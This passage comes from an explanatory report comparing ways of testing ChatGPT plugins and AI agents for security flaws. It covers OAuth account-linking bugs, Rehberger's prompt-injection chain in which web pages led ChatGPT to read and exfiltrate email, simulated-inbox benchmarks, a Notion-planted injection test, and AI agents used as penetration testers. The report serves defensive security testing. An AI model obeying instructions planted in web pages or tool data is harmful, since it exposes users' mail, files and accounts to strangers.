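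A positive test result shows that the agent follows instructions on a web page and can send data out, but whether anyone's mailbox is exposed also depends on the plugin and its settings. Zapier's confirmation step stopped the attack without any change to the model, so a scanner that tested only whether ChatGPT followed instructions on web pages would have given the same result before and after the fix. To detect the difference, a tester needed the Zapier plugin, a linked mailbox and an email to steal.

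### Ordinary web testing

A web tester with no interest in ChatGPT could have found the PluginLab and Kesem AI flaws, because testing for them doesn't involve a prompt. PluginLab's flaw is an insecure direct object reference, a well-known class of mistake that *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) defines as using an identifier supplied by the user to fetch something internal without checking whether that user may have it. The usual test is to change the identifier. For Kesem AI, the tester would change the redirect_uri and see whether the server refused it.

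In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran similar tests on 119 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside services. They built a semi-automated tool that reconstructs a server's OAuth process from its traffic, inspects it for mistakes, and sends altered requests where a response has to be tested. Every server had at least one flaw, and they found 325 in total. Many could expose sensitive data or let an attacker take over an account.

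Web testing works well on this kind of flaw once the tester has access to the server, but access was hard to get. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth. They kept the 1,118 that let a new client register automatically, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. After removing duplicates and servers that needed no login, they still couldn't test 573 of the rest. Of these, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 turned out not to support automatic registration.

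ChatGPT's plugins would not have met the first of these requirements. Each plugin maker gave OpenAI a client ID and secret by hand, so a tool like this one couldn't have registered itself as another client. A tester could still have used ChatGPT to test the plugins one at a time, as Salt Labs did.

Fully automatic web scanners also have trouble with this kind of work. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which scanners caught several kinds of input mistake but struggled to stay logged in, follow complicated workflows or spot flaws in an application's logic. Linking an account means logging in at two sites and following several redirects between them, so a scanner built to crawl one site could easily fail partway through.

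Even a thorough test of each server would have missed CORF, because the platform's mistake appears only when a tester mixes up two apps. Zhou and colleagues excluded such attacks by assuming the attacker had not compromised the servers.

Web testing wouldn't have caught the email theft either, because Zapier's plugin worked as designed. A tester who sent it a valid token and a request for the latest email would have received that email, and might at most have asked why the plugin didn't require confirmation.

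Finding the redirect_uri and member ID flaws, and probably the installation flaw, required web testers who knew OAuth. Endpoint scanners don't run the tests needed to find these flaws.

### Automation without prompts

COVScan needed so little human help that it is hard to argue that cross-app flaws need an expert every time.

COVScan tests the account-linking process and never sends a prompt, while garak sends only prompts. Even a fully automatic version of garak would therefore miss CORF on every platform. More automation wouldn't help endpoint scanners find these flaws, because they don't test the linking process.

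COVScan checks whether a platform keeps apps separate, but not whether it keeps users separate, so a platform can pass and still be open to session fixation, as Zapier or IFTTT seems to have been. To test for that, someone would need to start linking an account as one user and finish as another.

COVScan tests the platform's side of account linking, so it could give a good result for a platform whose apps include several with Kesem AI's flaw. Since it doesn't test the model, it also can't show whether a web page could make ChatGPT misuse an account that the user linked safely.

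### Simulated mailboxes

A tester can reproduce chained tool calls without using a real account. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, gives a model simulated tools, including an email inbox, and puts hostile instructions in the data those tools return. The model can read an email, follow the instructions in it and call another tool, and the benchmark can check the result.

Promptfoo's *OpenClaw at Work* describes a similar setup for OpenClaw, which the testers configured as a personal coding assistant. They ran it on their own machine and sent it to hostile web pages. The files it could steal were decoys, and its texts, emails and social media posts went to fake destinations where the testers could examine them.

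This would reproduce most of Rehberger's email chain, with some advantages over the original. Rehberger published a screenshot of a working attack, which doesn't show how often the attack worked. Lan and colleagues could run theirs 480 times because everything ran locally. Simulation also avoids the risk to real users that kept Iqbal and colleagues from submitting a malicious plugin to OpenAI's store.

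But a simulated tool does only what its author thought to include. If someone had simulated Chat with Code from its description, which didn't mention making repositories public, the most damaging instruction in Rehberger's attack would have failed, and the plugin would have looked safer than it was. A simulated Zapier could look less safe than the real one if it returned emails immediately after the real one had started asking for confirmation.

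The OAuth flaws can appear only in a simulation that includes account linking. A fake inbox can answer any request from the model without an authorization server, an authorization code or a second user. A developer could add these, but would then be testing their own login implementation, not PluginLab's.

Testers can also put a harmless attack in a real service. In SpecterOps' *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (2026), the tester wrote instructions on a page in Notion, a note-taking service, and asked an AI agent a question that made it read the page. One of the first instructions was to add a made-up word to the end of the answer. Most simple requests of this kind worked on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

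The made-up word is a good test signal because it is harmless and very unlikely to appear by chance. It shows that text in the connected service can control the agent's answer, which a fake inbox can't establish for a real product. But to find out whether a stranger could extract private data, SpecterOps would still have had to plant a request for that data and let the agent try to send it somewhere.

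### AI agents as testers

AI agents can already do parts of this work themselves. The evidence from 2026 covers source code and single accounts better than it covers account linking between two users.

Duarte, Oke and Melo (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, gave AI agents a structured way to search an application's code for missing checks on what a user is allowed to do. The agents found 19 of 30 published flaws, or 17 after excluding those they also reported in the repaired code. A second model confirmed only 51% of the agents' reports, so checking them would take some work.

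Duarte and colleagues designed their approach for the people who maintain an application. It needs the application's code, which Salt Labs and Rehberger didn't have. OpenAI or PluginLab could have used something like it on their own servers.

Other agents work from the outside, as in *VAST* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent attacks a live service by sending it web requests one at a time. The agent has to learn how the service works from its responses and error messages, then reach something its account shouldn't be able to access. This resembles the work behind the AskTheCode finding, but the prompt gives the agent only one username and password, and its only tool sends web requests. It therefore has no second user to play the victim and no browser to move between sites.

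*AI vs AI*, an undated post by the security company CodeWall, describes a closer case. CodeWall's agent attacked a recruiting platform that assigned new users to companies by email domain. The agent registered an account without help, got through the login with a fixed test code, and asked to join the company that matched its email address. CodeWall reports that the agent combined four bugs, none of them critical alone, to take over accounts across organisations.

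This shows that an agent can create an account when it needs one and work out how several small faults combine. A test for COAT or CORF would also need a malicious app and a victim whose browser follows the app's redirects. There is no obvious reason an agent with the right tools couldn't manage that too. If a person supplied two test accounts, a server and a browser whose traffic the agent can change, the agent would be doing what COVScan's users do by hand.

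The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is less optimistic and lists authorization flaws among the blind spots of AI penetration testing, along with attacks that exploit confusion over OAuth's state value to take over accounts. The list is also undated, and such judgements go out of date quickly.

Agents may have more trouble deciding what counts as a flaw. When ChatGPT links an account after a click, the same success message can appear whether Dana meant to link it or was attacked. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with repairs. Models working without extra help fixed about 38% of 46 real flaws on average in a single attempt, and about 66% with two simple aids. The paper lists working out exactly who is meant to have access in each application as an important next step. For account linking, a tester can give the agent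 that rule directly: the person who finishes linking must be the person who started, and the code must belong to the app they chose.
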